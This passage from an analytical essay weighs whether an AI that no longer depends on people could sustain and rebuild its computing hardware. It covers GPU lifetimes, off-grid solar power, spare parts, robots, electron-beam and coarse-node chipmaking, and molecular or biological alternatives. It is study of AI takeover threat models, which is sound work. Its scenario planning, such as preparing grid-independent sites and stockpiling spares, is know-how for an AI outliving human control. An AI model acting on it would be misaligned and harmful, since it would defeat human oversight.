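J is the current per unit of the wire's cross-sectional area, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A is a constant for that kind of wire. E is the energy an atom needs to move, about 0.9 electronvolts for copper. The exponent n is usually between 1 and 2. Cooling a wire from 85 °C to 55 °C makes it last about 14 times as long, and halving the current extends its life by a further factor of two to four.

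A whole GPU would gain less, because other parts fail for other reasons. Still, the Titan GPUs furthest from the cool air failed sooner, and so did those that did more work. If running a chip at half speed made it fail a quarter as often, it would do twice as much work before it failed, though the AI would have to wait longer for the results.

Repeated heating and cooling also damages chips, because the materials in a chip package expand by different amounts and crack the solder between them. An AI that ran its chips only in daylight would put them through 7,300 of these cycles in twenty years, so it would do better to run fewer chips continuously.

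The AI could run only some of its chips and store the rest as spares. If it ran one million and stored 15 million, and running chips failed at 5 per cent a year, it would need 50,000 spares a year. If stored chips also failed at 1 per cent a year, the spares would last 139 years, compared with 55 years if the AI ran all 16 million from the start. The 1 per cent rate is only a guess, and achieving it would require dry, clean storage.

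A working system also needs some spares ready at all times. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error data from an American supercomputer to project that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to cover GPUs that were out of action. If each GPU were available 99.9 per cent of the time, these systems would need only a quarter as much extra capacity.

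### Power without a grid

In late 2025 the world's AI data centres drew about 29.6 gigawatts, of which the chips used 11.8, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. The world's stock of AI chips was then equivalent to about 17.1 million H100s, so each H100-equivalent needed about 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and networking.

One panel per chip, as Byrnes pictures, is therefore too few for this kind of hardware. A 400-watt panel averages perhaps 70 watts after accounting for night and cloud, so an H100 in a data centre needs about 25 panels. But the world has plenty of panels. A solar farm rated at 100 megawatts could run about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a hundred such farms could run a million. Moving servers to the solar farms would be easier than moving millions of panels to the data centres.

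Each H100-equivalent needs about 24 kilowatt-hours of storage to run through a 14-hour night. The AI could run a million of them overnight on about 400,000 electric car batteries, plus more for bad weather.

The beginning would be the most dangerous period. A data centre's backup generators typically have fuel for a few days at most. Solar farms usually shut down when the grid does, because most of their inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current, need a grid to follow. Unless the AI had already prepared at least one site that could run without the grid, its robots would have to rewire one within days. Having several sites would be much safer. If ten sites each had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, all ten would fail only about once in a thousand tries.

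### Parts that fail before the chips

A GPU is useless without power, cooling and stored data, and much of the equipment that provides them wears out sooner than a chip might.

| Part | Typical life | Main cause of failure | What the AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | 25 to 30 years or more, losing about 0.5% of output a year | Moisture, broken connections | Use spare panels |
| Inverter | 10 to 15 years | Capacitors dry out, power transistors fail | Replace both; fairly crude power transistors will do |
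| Lithium-ion battery | 10 to 15 years | Unwanted chemical reactions | Make lead-acid batteries, which are simpler |
| Server power supply | 5 to 10 years | Capacitors and fans | Swap parts between servers |
| Fan or coolant pump | 5 to 10 years | Worn bearings | Make new bearings and motors |
| Disk or flash drive | 5 to 10 years | Worn bearings; flash memory loses its charge | Copy the data to other drives regularly |

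Suppose 5 per cent of GPUs fail each year, along with 5 per cent of power supplies, 10 per cent of pumps and 2 per cent of drives, and each server has one of each. If nobody repairs anything, servers fail at a combined rate of 22 per cent a year, and only 1.2 per cent still work after twenty years. If robots move good parts from dead servers to live ones, pumps become the limit, and 13.5 per cent of servers still work. If the AI can also make pumps, GPUs and power supplies become the limit, at 37 per cent. A workshop that can make decent pump bearings would therefore nearly triple the AI's remaining computing power, decades before the AI could make a processor.

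All of this takes robots, which may wear out before the chips do. If the AI started with 40,000 humanoids and half of those remaining broke beyond repair each year, it would have about 1,250 after five years and 39 after ten. Factories also contain millions of robot arms, but most are bolted to the floor and would first serve as a source of motors and gears. Byrnes notes that students have built remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can cook and clean. The students bought new parts, though, while the AI in his scenario would have to scavenge or make them. The AI might have only a few years to start making robots, even if it had decades to build a chip plant.

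## Would a simpler chain making worse chips be enough?

An AI that had lost the chip industry wouldn't have to rebuild it as it was. Byrnes expects a minimal chip supply chain to be far simpler than the present one, which companies have optimised for cost rather than simplicity. His example is electron-beam lithography, in which a focused beam of electrons draws the circuit on the wafer without a mask. He thinks electron-beam machines have better resolution than EUV scanners and are enormously easier to build. But they are very slow, so he imagines millions of them in warehouses that cover square kilometres. No company would pay for that, but an AI in the salvage or bare-ground case, with robots and plenty of time, might build it.

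Byrnes is right that money shapes the choice of tools. SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* puts the price of an EUV scanner at $225 million and the value of the wafers it helps finish each year at more than $650 million, so chipmakers have little reason to try anything else. But a tool with fewer parts is usually cheaper, so saving money often favors simpler tools. For each part of the chain, it matters whether chipmakers made it complicated to save money or because chips don't work otherwise.

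### How slow is an electron beam?

A resist needs a certain electric charge per unit of area, called the dose. If the dose is Q and the beam carries a current I, exposing an area A takes at least

t = Q A / I

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres. At a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a current of 100 nanoamperes, an electron-beam writer takes 707,000 seconds, or 8.2 days, to expose one layer. According to van Gerven, in *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*, the latest standard EUV scanner exposes more than 220 wafers an hour, or one about every 16 seconds. Matching that speed would take about 43,000 electron-beam writers, which would cost more than $100 billion at a few million dollars each.

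Both beam figures are generous. A test at Georgia Tech found that a common resist needed 250 to 400 microcoulombs per square centimetre. A worked example in Greibe's lecture slides, *E-beam Lithography @ DTU Danchip* (2015), uses a dose of 300 and a beam of only 2 nanoamperes. A single-beam research machine delivers at most about 100 nanoamperes.

The time also depends on the pattern, because a single beam can skip the areas it doesn't need to expose. It might have to expose half the wafer for a layer of wiring, but only a twentieth for a layer of small contact holes.

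| Beam current | Dose (µC/cm²) | Share of wafer exposed | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nA | 300 | All | 3.4 years |
| 100 nA | 100 | All | 8.2 days |
| 100 nA | 100 | Half | 4.1 days |
| 100 nA | 100 | One-twentieth | 9.8 hours |
| 1,000 nA | 100 | All | 20 hours |

A more sensitive resist would need a smaller dose, but electrons arrive at random, and a small feature needs enough of them to average out the randomness. At 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, about 2,500 electrons land on a square 20 nm wide. That number typically varies by its square root, which is 50, or 2 per cent. At a hundredth of the dose, only 25 electrons would land there, and the variation would be 20 per cent. But a square 200 nm wide would still receive 2,500 electrons at the lower dose. Electron beams could therefore write coarse patterns much faster than fine ones, if chemists could make a resist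 that sensitive.

Raising the current blurs the spot, because electrons repel one another. The machine also has to steer a stronger beam faster. At the dose above, a 100-nanoampere beam drawing a pattern in 10 nm steps has to expose a billion spots a second. Single-beam writers manage roughly 100 million, and at that speed a full layer would take 82 days instead of eight.

### Many beams

Toolmakers get around the steering problem by splitting the beam into many, so that each has far fewer spots to draw. IMS Nanofabrication's *Our products* lists a mask writer with 262,144 beams, which together carry at most 1,000 nanoamperes. That is only ten times the current of the best single beam, so exposing a whole wafer would take 20 hours. IMS's latest machine has 590,000 beams and writes masks for 2 nm chips more than ten times as fast as its single-beam predecessors, according to *Electron Multibeam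 Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026).

Other companies write directly on wafers. SecureFoundry (2025), an American firm, says its machine patterned a 100 mm wafer in 15 minutes with 65,000 beams and suits nodes from 22 to 65 nm. A 300 mm wafer has nine times the area, so a layer would take two and a quarter hours at that rate. The press release omits the dose and the size of the features in the test. Mapper, a Dutch company, built a machine with about the same number of beams before it went bankrupt in 2018.

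The American company Multibeam makes machines in which miniature columns, each with its own beam, write different parts of the wafer at once (LaPedus, *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*). According to a press release on Business Wire, Multibeam's first platform is the only production tool that can print features under 50 nm on 200 mm wafers. In July, Multibeam (2026) announced its first order from Taiwan for its second-generation system, which a university there will use for research. Nobody seems to be using these machines to print every layer of a chip in large volumes.

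Splitting the beam gives up some of the simplicity that attracted Byrnes. Each beam needs its own switch, and in an IMS mask writer those switches sit on a chip. An AI with no chip industry would have to salvage such chips, make them at a coarse node, or start with single-beam machines.

If an AI used single-beam writers for the 45 or so layers of a 28 nm process, at 4.1 days per layer, each wafer would take 184 days of writing. Making 1,000 wafers a month would require about 6,000 machines, or about 140 at SecureFoundry's claimed speed. Byrnes's millions of machines would be far more than necessary to replace worn-out processors, since a million single-beam writers could make 163,000 wafers a month, more than the output of three large fabs.

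But more machines wouldn't make any one wafer finish sooner. A wafer that spends 184 days under electron beams takes longer in lithography alone than a 2 nm wafer now spends in the whole fab. That delay would badly slow the rounds of trial and correction that a new process needs. The AI could learn faster on smaller wafers. A wafer half an inch across has an area of about 1.2 square centimetres, so the same beam could write half that area in ten minutes, and repeat this for all 45 layers in less than eight hours.

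To make chips in larger volumes, the AI would do better to use electron beams to write masks, as the industry does now. The IMS machine writes a mask in less than ten hours, and an optical scanner can then use the mask to print thousands of wafers. The scanner could be fairly simple if the features were large. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:400L*, which is still on sale, uses a mercury lamp to print features down to 220 nm.

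### The rest of the fab

Exposure is one of about ten steps in making a layer of a chip. An AI that replaced its scanners with electron beams would still need to purify silicon, grow crystals, deposit films, etch them, dope the silicon and polish the wafer. These steps serve physical purposes rather than saving money. For example, silicon with too much stray boron conducts wrongly at any node, whichever lithography machine is used.

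A single electron beam would make alignment harder in one respect, because it would have to stay accurate for days, while a scanner has to for only a few seconds. Immersion scanners aligned layers to within about 3 nm in 2010, around the time of the 28 nm node, and later models reached 1.4 nm, according to Raaijmakers. The electron-beam machine would have to hold that accuracy while the wafer expanded and shrank with every slight change in temperature and stray charge on the resist pushed the beam sideways. It would have to stop often to find its alignment marks again.

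Electron beams do simplify a few things. The AI wouldn't need masks while it was still changing its designs. It could also use PMMA, the plastic in acrylic glass, as a resist. PMMA is much easier to make than the resists used with modern scanners, though it needs a higher dose.

Larger features simplify chipmaking much more than electron beams do. A particle usually has to be about as large as a feature to kill a chip, and a common rule is that the number of particles above a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size. Features at 180 nm are 6.4 times as large as at 28 nm, so about 41 times fewer particles matter. In a dirty fab with 4 killer defects per square centimetre at 28 nm, a chip of 1 square centimetre would yield 2 per cent. At 180 nm, the same fab would have about 0.1 killer defects per square centimetre and yield 91 per cent. Chipmakers also needed only about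 25 masks for 180 nm chips, and wired them with aluminium, which doesn't require the barrier layers and plating baths that copper does.

### Small fabs and other ways to print

In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, completed a chip with 100 transistors and features of 10 micrometres in his parents' garage. He projected the patterns through a microscope with a modified video projector. Of his first 15 chips, at least one worked completely. If failures were independent, a yield of one in 15 would mean that about 97.3 per cent of his transistors worked. At that rate, practically no chip as large as Intel's 4004, which had 2,300 transistors, would have worked. Zeloof had no cleanroom and no staff, so an organised effort could surely do better. But he bought his wafers with the gate's insulating film and silicon layer already on them, which spared him two of the more delicate steps.

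Minimal Fab, a Japanese project led by the research institute AIST, uses wafers half an inch across and tools about 30 cm wide. The wafers travel between tools in sealed capsules, so the building needs no cleanroom. Its users have made working circuits, generally with features of around a micrometre or more. Each wafer holds about one chip, which suits companies that want a few specialised chips and would also suit an AI trying to test a process quickly.

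Cubefab is less far along. The American company Nanotronics plans to pack small automated fabs in shipping containers. According to Fudzilla, the company says it could build one in less than a year, run it with about 30 people who needn't be chip experts, and put up four for under $100 million. It had not yet built a prototype when it made these estimates.

In nanoimprint lithography, a machine presses a patterned mould into a liquid resist and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. It needs no projection lens, so wavelength doesn't limit the resolution. Canon sells a machine that prints lines 14 nm wide and delivered one to a Texas research institute in 2024. Because the mould touches the resist, a trapped particle can damage the mould and spoil every later print. An electron-beam writer also has to draw the mould's pattern at full size, which is harder than drawing a scanner's mask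 at four times that size.

Substrate, a startup in California, wants to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator tens of metres long. Magnets make the accelerator's electrons wiggle and give off X-rays, which mirrors direct onto the wafer. The company has shown features of 12 nm, according to Sacra, and promises finished wafers for about $10,000 by the end of the decade, when it expects rivals' wafers to cost up to $100,000 (Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators*). With an accelerator, an AI wouldn't need to explode tin, but it would still have to build very smooth mirrors and a fast, accurate wafer stage.

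All of these projects buy most of what they use from the existing industry.

| Route | Results | Main things its builders still buy |
|---|---|---|
| Zeloof's garage | 100-transistor chips | Coated wafers, chemicals, projector, microscope, computer |
| Minimal Fab | Working circuits with large features | Wafers, gases, chemicals, electronics for the tools |
| Cubefab | A plan | Probably nearly everything |
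| Multi-beam direct writing | Patterned wafers | Wafers, resist, control chips, all other fab tools |
| Nanoimprint | 14 nm lines | Moulds, wafers, resist, all other fab tools |
| X-ray lithography | 12 nm features, according to the company | Wafers, resist, accelerator parts, all other fab tools |

Zeloof's fab and Minimal Fab are the most relevant examples for an AI starting with little, because they shrink the whole fab instead of replacing one tool. They show that a very small plant can turn purchased materials into working transistors. Neither has tried to make wafers from quartz.

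### What worse chips cost in computing

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Google began using in 2015 to run neural networks, is a good test of what a 28 nm chip can do. The table compares it with Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. Operations in the table are 8-bit multiplications and additions.

| | TPU (28 nm) | B200 (4 nm class) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 92 trillion | 4,500 trillion |
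| Power | 75 W | 1,000 W |
| Energy per operation | 0.82 picojoules | 0.22 picojoules |
| Memory bandwidth | 34 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| TPUs to match one B200's arithmetic | 49 | |
| TPUs to match one B200's memory bandwidth | 235 | |

Matching one B200's arithmetic would take 49 TPUs using 3.7 kilowatts, less than four times the B200's power. Memory is the bigger weakness. Google found that slow memory held the TPU to an average of less than 4 trillion of a possible 92 trillion operations a second on the networks it used for language. Matching a B200's memory bandwidth would take 235 TPUs using almost 18 kilowatts.

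Better memory was possible at 28 nm. In 2015 AMD sold a 28 nm graphics processor with an early form of high-bandwidth memory that delivered 512 gigabytes a second, so 16 of them would match a B200's memory bandwidth. Matching a B200 in both memory bandwidth and arithmetic would take about 50 chips that combined this memory with the TPU's arithmetic units. They would take up about a quarter of a wafer, roughly ten times the silicon in a B200, and use four times the power or somewhat more.

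A chip's design can matter more than its process node. Like the TPU, the GPUs in Oak Ridge's Titan were made on a 28 nm process, but they used about 60 picojoules per 32-bit operation, over 70 times what the TPU used per 8-bit operation. An AI that went back to an old process could still use the newer designs.

### How low could the node fall?

Below 28 nm's level, rough scaling rules give an idea of the cost. If features are s times larger, s² times fewer circuits fit in the same area, and each runs about s times slower, so

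operations per second per unit of area ∝ 1 / s³

The energy per operation depends on the size of the circuit and on the square of its voltage V:

energy per operation ∝ s V²

These rules are crude, but the first is accurate to within about a factor of three for a neural-network chip that the American company Adaptive Solutions sold in the early 1990s.

They still need a figure for how much computing a mind requires. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming PC from 2023 would be enough for human-level AI at human speed. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, but raised that to 100 after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books. The table therefore assumes 10¹⁴ operations a second and 100 gigabytes of memory. It starts from the TPU, uses voltages and memory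 chips typical of each node, and assumes that every chip works. It leaves out the memory's power use, which could be as large as the figures given.

| Node | Power for arithmetic | 400-watt solar panels | Wafers of processors | Wafers of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 82 W | 1 or 2 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 180 nm | 2.1 kW | 30 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 1 micrometre | 90 kW | 1,300 | 230 | 540 |
| 10 micrometres | 8 MW | 120,000 | 230,000 | 110,000 |

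A fab making 1,000 wafers a month would take 28 years to make enough chips for one mind at 10 micrometres, which is about what Zeloof achieved. At 1 micrometre, it would take about three weeks. At 180 nm, it could make enough chips for more than 150 minds a month, and each mind would need about as many solar panels as an H100 in a data centre.

Communication adds a further limit at the coarse end. A mind made from 1-micrometre chips would be spread across about 160,000 processors and 760,000 memory chips. Suppose it is a language model like GPT-3, with 96 layers that each work on a list of 12,288 numbers. If the chips have to exchange that list twice per layer, at one byte per number, and each receives 2 megabytes a second, as fast links between chips did in the 1980s, then the exchanges take

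2 × 96 × 12,288 / 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 seconds

for each token, which is a word or part of a word. An AI could plan a factory at that speed, but it would be too slow to catch a part that a robot had dropped. With links of a gigabyte a second, which are feasible at 180 nm, the exchanges take 2.4 milliseconds.

Reliability would suffer too. If each chip failed once in ten million hours on average, a mind with 920,000 chips would lose one about every 11 hours. The AI could manage this by building in spares and using a robot to swap boards, but it would need both for every mind.

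Byrnes may also be too optimistic about how much computing a mind needs. Joseph Carlsmith, writing for Open Philanthropy, thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain, and sees a less than 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. If it took 10²¹, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have run only about 30 minds. Byrnes writes that his story of rebuilding "basically falls apart" if controlling each robot takes 10,000 high-end GPUs. Even with 28 nm chips, matching that many GPUs would take about 680 kilowatts, or the output of nearly 10,000 solar panels.

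Suppose an AI is willing to spend about 100 wafers and 1,000 solar panels on each mind. By the same scaling rules, the coarsest node it could use is roughly:

| Operations per second per mind | Coarsest node |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 500 nm |
| 10¹⁵ | 250 nm |
| 10¹⁶ | 100 nm |
| 10¹⁷ | 28 nm |

The budget is arbitrary, and a single mind could justify a far larger budget if it were the first. But if Byrnes or Carlsmith is roughly right about how much computing is needed, the AI could print its chips with mercury lamps. It would then need only a few electron-beam machines to write the masks, instead of Byrnes's warehouses.

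The warehouses become useful when a mind needs more computing power than that. At 10¹⁶ operations a second and 100 nm, the processors for one mind would fill about 23 wafers, and single-beam machines would need about 3,100 machine-days to write all their layers. A hundred thousand machines could write the processors for about 32 minds a day. At 10¹⁷ operations a second and 28 nm, an immersion scanner would help greatly, but the AI would then have to build one of the machines that the simpler chain was meant to avoid.

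## Could another technology replace chip fabrication?

An AI wouldn't need scanners, or even silicon wafers, if it could invent a different way to make computers. Living things suggest two possibilities. Cells copy themselves using molecular machinery, so an AI might design its own molecular machines and have them build computers atom by atom. Brains compute, so an AI might grow computers from cells. Cells and brains are made mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, and need no mines or fabs, but no organism makes a computer that could run an existing AI.

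### Atomically precise manufacturing

In the 1980s the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed a kind of factory that would mechanically move reactive molecules into position, so that each one bonds at a chosen place. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random. Drexler's process is called mechanosynthesis, and using it to make whole products is called atomically precise manufacturing.

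Drexler expects these factories to be fast because their parts would be tiny. If an arm shrinks to a millionth of its length and its tip moves at the same speed, it makes a million times as many movements a second. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), he predicts about a million chemical steps a second.

Even at that speed, one arm could not make chips in useful numbers. Silicon has about 50 atoms per cubic nanometre, so a cube 20 nm wide, roughly enough for a transistor, contains 400,000 atoms. An arm that placed two atoms per step would need more than six years to build a billion of these cubes, which contain 4 × 10¹⁴ atoms in total. A million arms would need about three minutes, so the arms would first have to build more arms. An arm of four million atoms could build a copy of itself in two seconds, but a whole factory would also need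 power, raw materials and controls.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues from biology that such factories are possible. Algae are solar-powered factories about a micrometre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Inside them, ribosomes read genetic instructions and join amino acids into the specified protein. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. According to the supplement, proteins evolved to rely on weak forces because these make it easier for small random changes to improve a protein. An engineer could aim directly for stronger materials, using proteins to build the first tools.

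Cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but these machines work in water and with a narrow range of materials. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second and picks the wrong one once in several thousand. Cells can tolerate these errors because they recycle faulty proteins. Some algae build finely patterned shells of silica, but no known organism makes silicon crystals or wires them into circuits.

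### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic of Drexler's idea was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. He argued in 2001 that a machine would need "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so there wouldn't be room for enough of them, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, much as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that a machine limited to chemistry in water couldn't make silicon, steel or copper.

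Drexler then explained that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms, rather than a liquid, would move the molecules and keep them apart until they were needed, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could choose a different one. Smalley was unconvinced because he thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably, as Baum reports.

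Drexler claims less than critics sometimes suggest. He told Open Philanthropy (2015) that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". To build computers, an AI would need only a set of reactions that could make switches, wires and more assemblers.

A US National Research Council committee reviewed the dispute in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). It found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but too few experiments had tested the main ideas. Nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of the proposed factories. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

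The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, and to studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky was right, but the first satellite was launched 54 years later, and nobody has built a space elevator.

### Placing carbon on silicon

In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a project to build a molecular factory out of diamond-like materials. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 essay by a computational physicist, the project planned to sell its factories by 2030, but almost everyone involved worked on theory. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months with just a few blurry images of its surface. Researchers can repair a damaged microscope tip by pressing it gently into silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move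 the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. The essay estimates that molecular factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

Freitas and Merkle are also among the authors of a more successful experiment on silicon, which Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They work at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company. Their method places two carbon atoms at a time:

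1. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, leaving two sites that are ready to bond.
2. The researchers remove an iodine atom from the end of a molecule standing on a second surface, which exposes a pair of carbon atoms.
3. They push the surfaces together and pull them apart again, going 0.05 nm closer each time and taking an image after each attempt.
4. Eventually the carbon pair bonds to the silicon, breaks away from its molecule and stays behind.

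They then move to a fresh molecule and repeat the process. The table gives the results for four steps that together build two chains of four carbon atoms.

| Step | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

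Multiplying the four rates gives a 70 per cent chance of completing both chains. The largest pattern has nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. At 93 per cent per pair, nine placements in a row succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. The images reveal mistakes, so a machine could discard bad structures. It would still need far higher success rates to make anything large.

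Speed is an even bigger problem. If each placement takes ten minutes, one machine would need nearly four billion years to place the atoms in the billion transistors described earlier.

The experiment refutes Smalley's claim that this kind of chemistry needs something like an enzyme in a liquid, because the reactions took place between dry surfaces at 4 degrees above absolute zero. His guess about a short list of reactions still stands, because Cowie and colleagues added one kind of building block to only two kinds of site. The company has also removed chosen hydrogen and silicon atoms, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*.

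Researchers have already made working electronics with a related method. The National Research Council notes that an Australian group placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen positions in a silicon crystal in 2004. In 2012, Australian researchers made a transistor from one such atom. The transistor worked only near absolute zero, and the researchers still needed ordinary silicon to hold the atom.

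### DNA as a first step

Drexler suggested in 2003 that engineers could begin with molecules that assemble themselves in a liquid, then use those to build machines with more control. DNA is the most developed material for this. In a technique called DNA origami, about 200 short strands fold a long strand into a chosen shape, typically around 100 nm across. Billions of copies can form in a test tube within hours. In 2018 a team in Munich built a 25 nm DNA arm that an electric field could turn within milliseconds.

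Errors are common. Another Munich team found that individual short strands were present in 48 to 95 per cent of structures, depending on their position. If each of 200 strands had a 90 per cent chance of being present, fewer than one structure in a billion would be complete. According to the National Research Council, simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so yields fall as designs gain parts. Cells avoid this problem by detecting and repairing errors.

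DNA can also compute, but very slowly. In 2011 researchers at the California Institute of Technology built a circuit from 130 DNA strands that took up to ten hours to find the square root of a four-bit number, rounded down.

DNA may be more useful for arranging faster materials. In 2020 researchers in China used it to line up carbon nanotubes as little as 10.4 nm apart. The nanotubes can carry current in a transistor, but the researchers made the electrical contacts by electron-beam lithography, so DNA has so far added a step to chip fabrication without replacing the others.

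### Growing computers from cells

Byrnes points out that since brains exist, it must be possible to grow brain-like computers. He imagines robots tending them in vats, supplied mainly with plants and oxygen. In their dialogue, Cotra and Lee discuss a broader possibility, in which AI directs laboratory research that produces small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Cotra finds it hard to confidently rule this out. Forethought treats nanotechnology as the last of three industrial stages, and notes that fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days.

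A human brain grows from a single cell and uses about 20 watts, roughly a hundredth of what an H100 needs in a data centre. But an AI that runs on chips is a file, which other chips can load and run within minutes. A brain stores much of what it knows in the strengths of about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, and nobody knows how to set those strengths from outside. Even if a machine could set a million connections a second, loading one brain would take about three years. An AI could teach each brain as people teach children, but that takes years too. Neurons also fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a mind made from them would lose much of the speed that chips offer.

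Existing devices that compute with living neurons are far smaller than a human brain. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its collaborators reported that about 800,000 neurons on a chip had become slightly better at the video game Pong, though their rallies remained short. A human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons. Growing larger pieces of tissue is difficult because oxygen can travel only a fraction of a millimetre without blood vessels, so the cells in the middle die. Cortical Labs began selling a computer containing human neurons in 2025, and says it can keep them alive for up to six months.

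These devices also rely on silicon chips to carry signals to and from the neurons. That isn't a serious obstacle if the electrodes can be tens of micrometres apart, because an AI could make such chips in a very crude fab.

An AI might design tissue that is faster than a brain and easier to program. But the more the design differs from a brain, the less the existence of brains shows that it will work.

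### How much research could better thinking replace?

Both routes depend on research that nobody has done yet. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find some alternative to ordinary robots, but that it might take decades. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need much less time, because they believe designing molecular machines is mostly a matter of thinking.

A simple model shows where they disagree. Suppose people would need Y years to develop a technology and would spend a share s of that time waiting for experiments. If an AI does all the thinking instantly and needs only 1/k as much experimental time, it takes

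T = s Y / k

If experiments take up half of the essay's 60 years, and the AI thinks fast enough that its thinking adds almost no time, the total depends only on k. The AI would need 30 years if k is 1 and three years if k is 10.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* from If Anyone Builds It gives several reasons to expect a large k. An AI could learn more from old data, find faster tests, run many at once, or build a device that works whichever of ten theories is right. Its examples include Einstein, who developed general relativity from very little data, and the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early after its methods improved.

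Neither example does much to settle the question. The genome project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, though most of the mapping happened in the last two years. Einstein was looking for a general law, while Moriarty's team was stopped by the practical difficulty of repairing a tip on diamond.

Chemical calculations are also hard even for a very fast thinker. There are about 34 billion ways to arrange 20 electrons among 20 orbitals, with half the electrons in each spin state. For 40 electrons among 40 orbitals, there are about 2 × 10²². Chemists use approximations to avoid considering every arrangement, but these can be wrong. In one of the diamond project's simulations, a tool failed to leave its carbon pair on the surface four times out of five. In a later, more advanced simulation, it succeeded every time, according to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. An experiment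 would be the obvious way to find out which simulation was right.

AlphaFold, an AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better evidence for a large k. It can predict in minutes many structures that might take months or years to determine in a laboratory. But its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined experimentally over half a century. For carbon placement, by contrast, Cowie and colleagues report 351 attempts. In Lam Research's simulated etching contest, where there was also much less data than AlphaFold had, the best combination of engineer and algorithm only halved the cost of finding a recipe.

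In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a reader guesses that a million superintelligences working for a few years would have about a 50 per cent chance of building some very powerful molecular factory. The author thinks experiments would slow them down, because laboratories staffed by people would move at human speed and automated ones would take more than a few years to build. The reader thinks a specialised automated laboratory might take less than a year, and no more than a few years, if people followed the AIs' instructions. Both say they are guessing. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests a more systematic approach of choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do, and estimating how long the work would take.

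The laboratory also needs supplies from the industry that the AI hopes to replace. To repeat the carbon experiment, it would need very pure silicon crystals, a high vacuum, control electronics and a refrigerator that reaches 4 degrees above absolute zero, which in practice requires helium. In the expansion case, the AI could buy all of these and might finish its research before it had to do without people. In the salvage case, it could use abandoned laboratories for as long as its robots could maintain them. But in the bare-ground case, the AI would have to build much of the ordinary supply chain before it could begin looking for a replacement.
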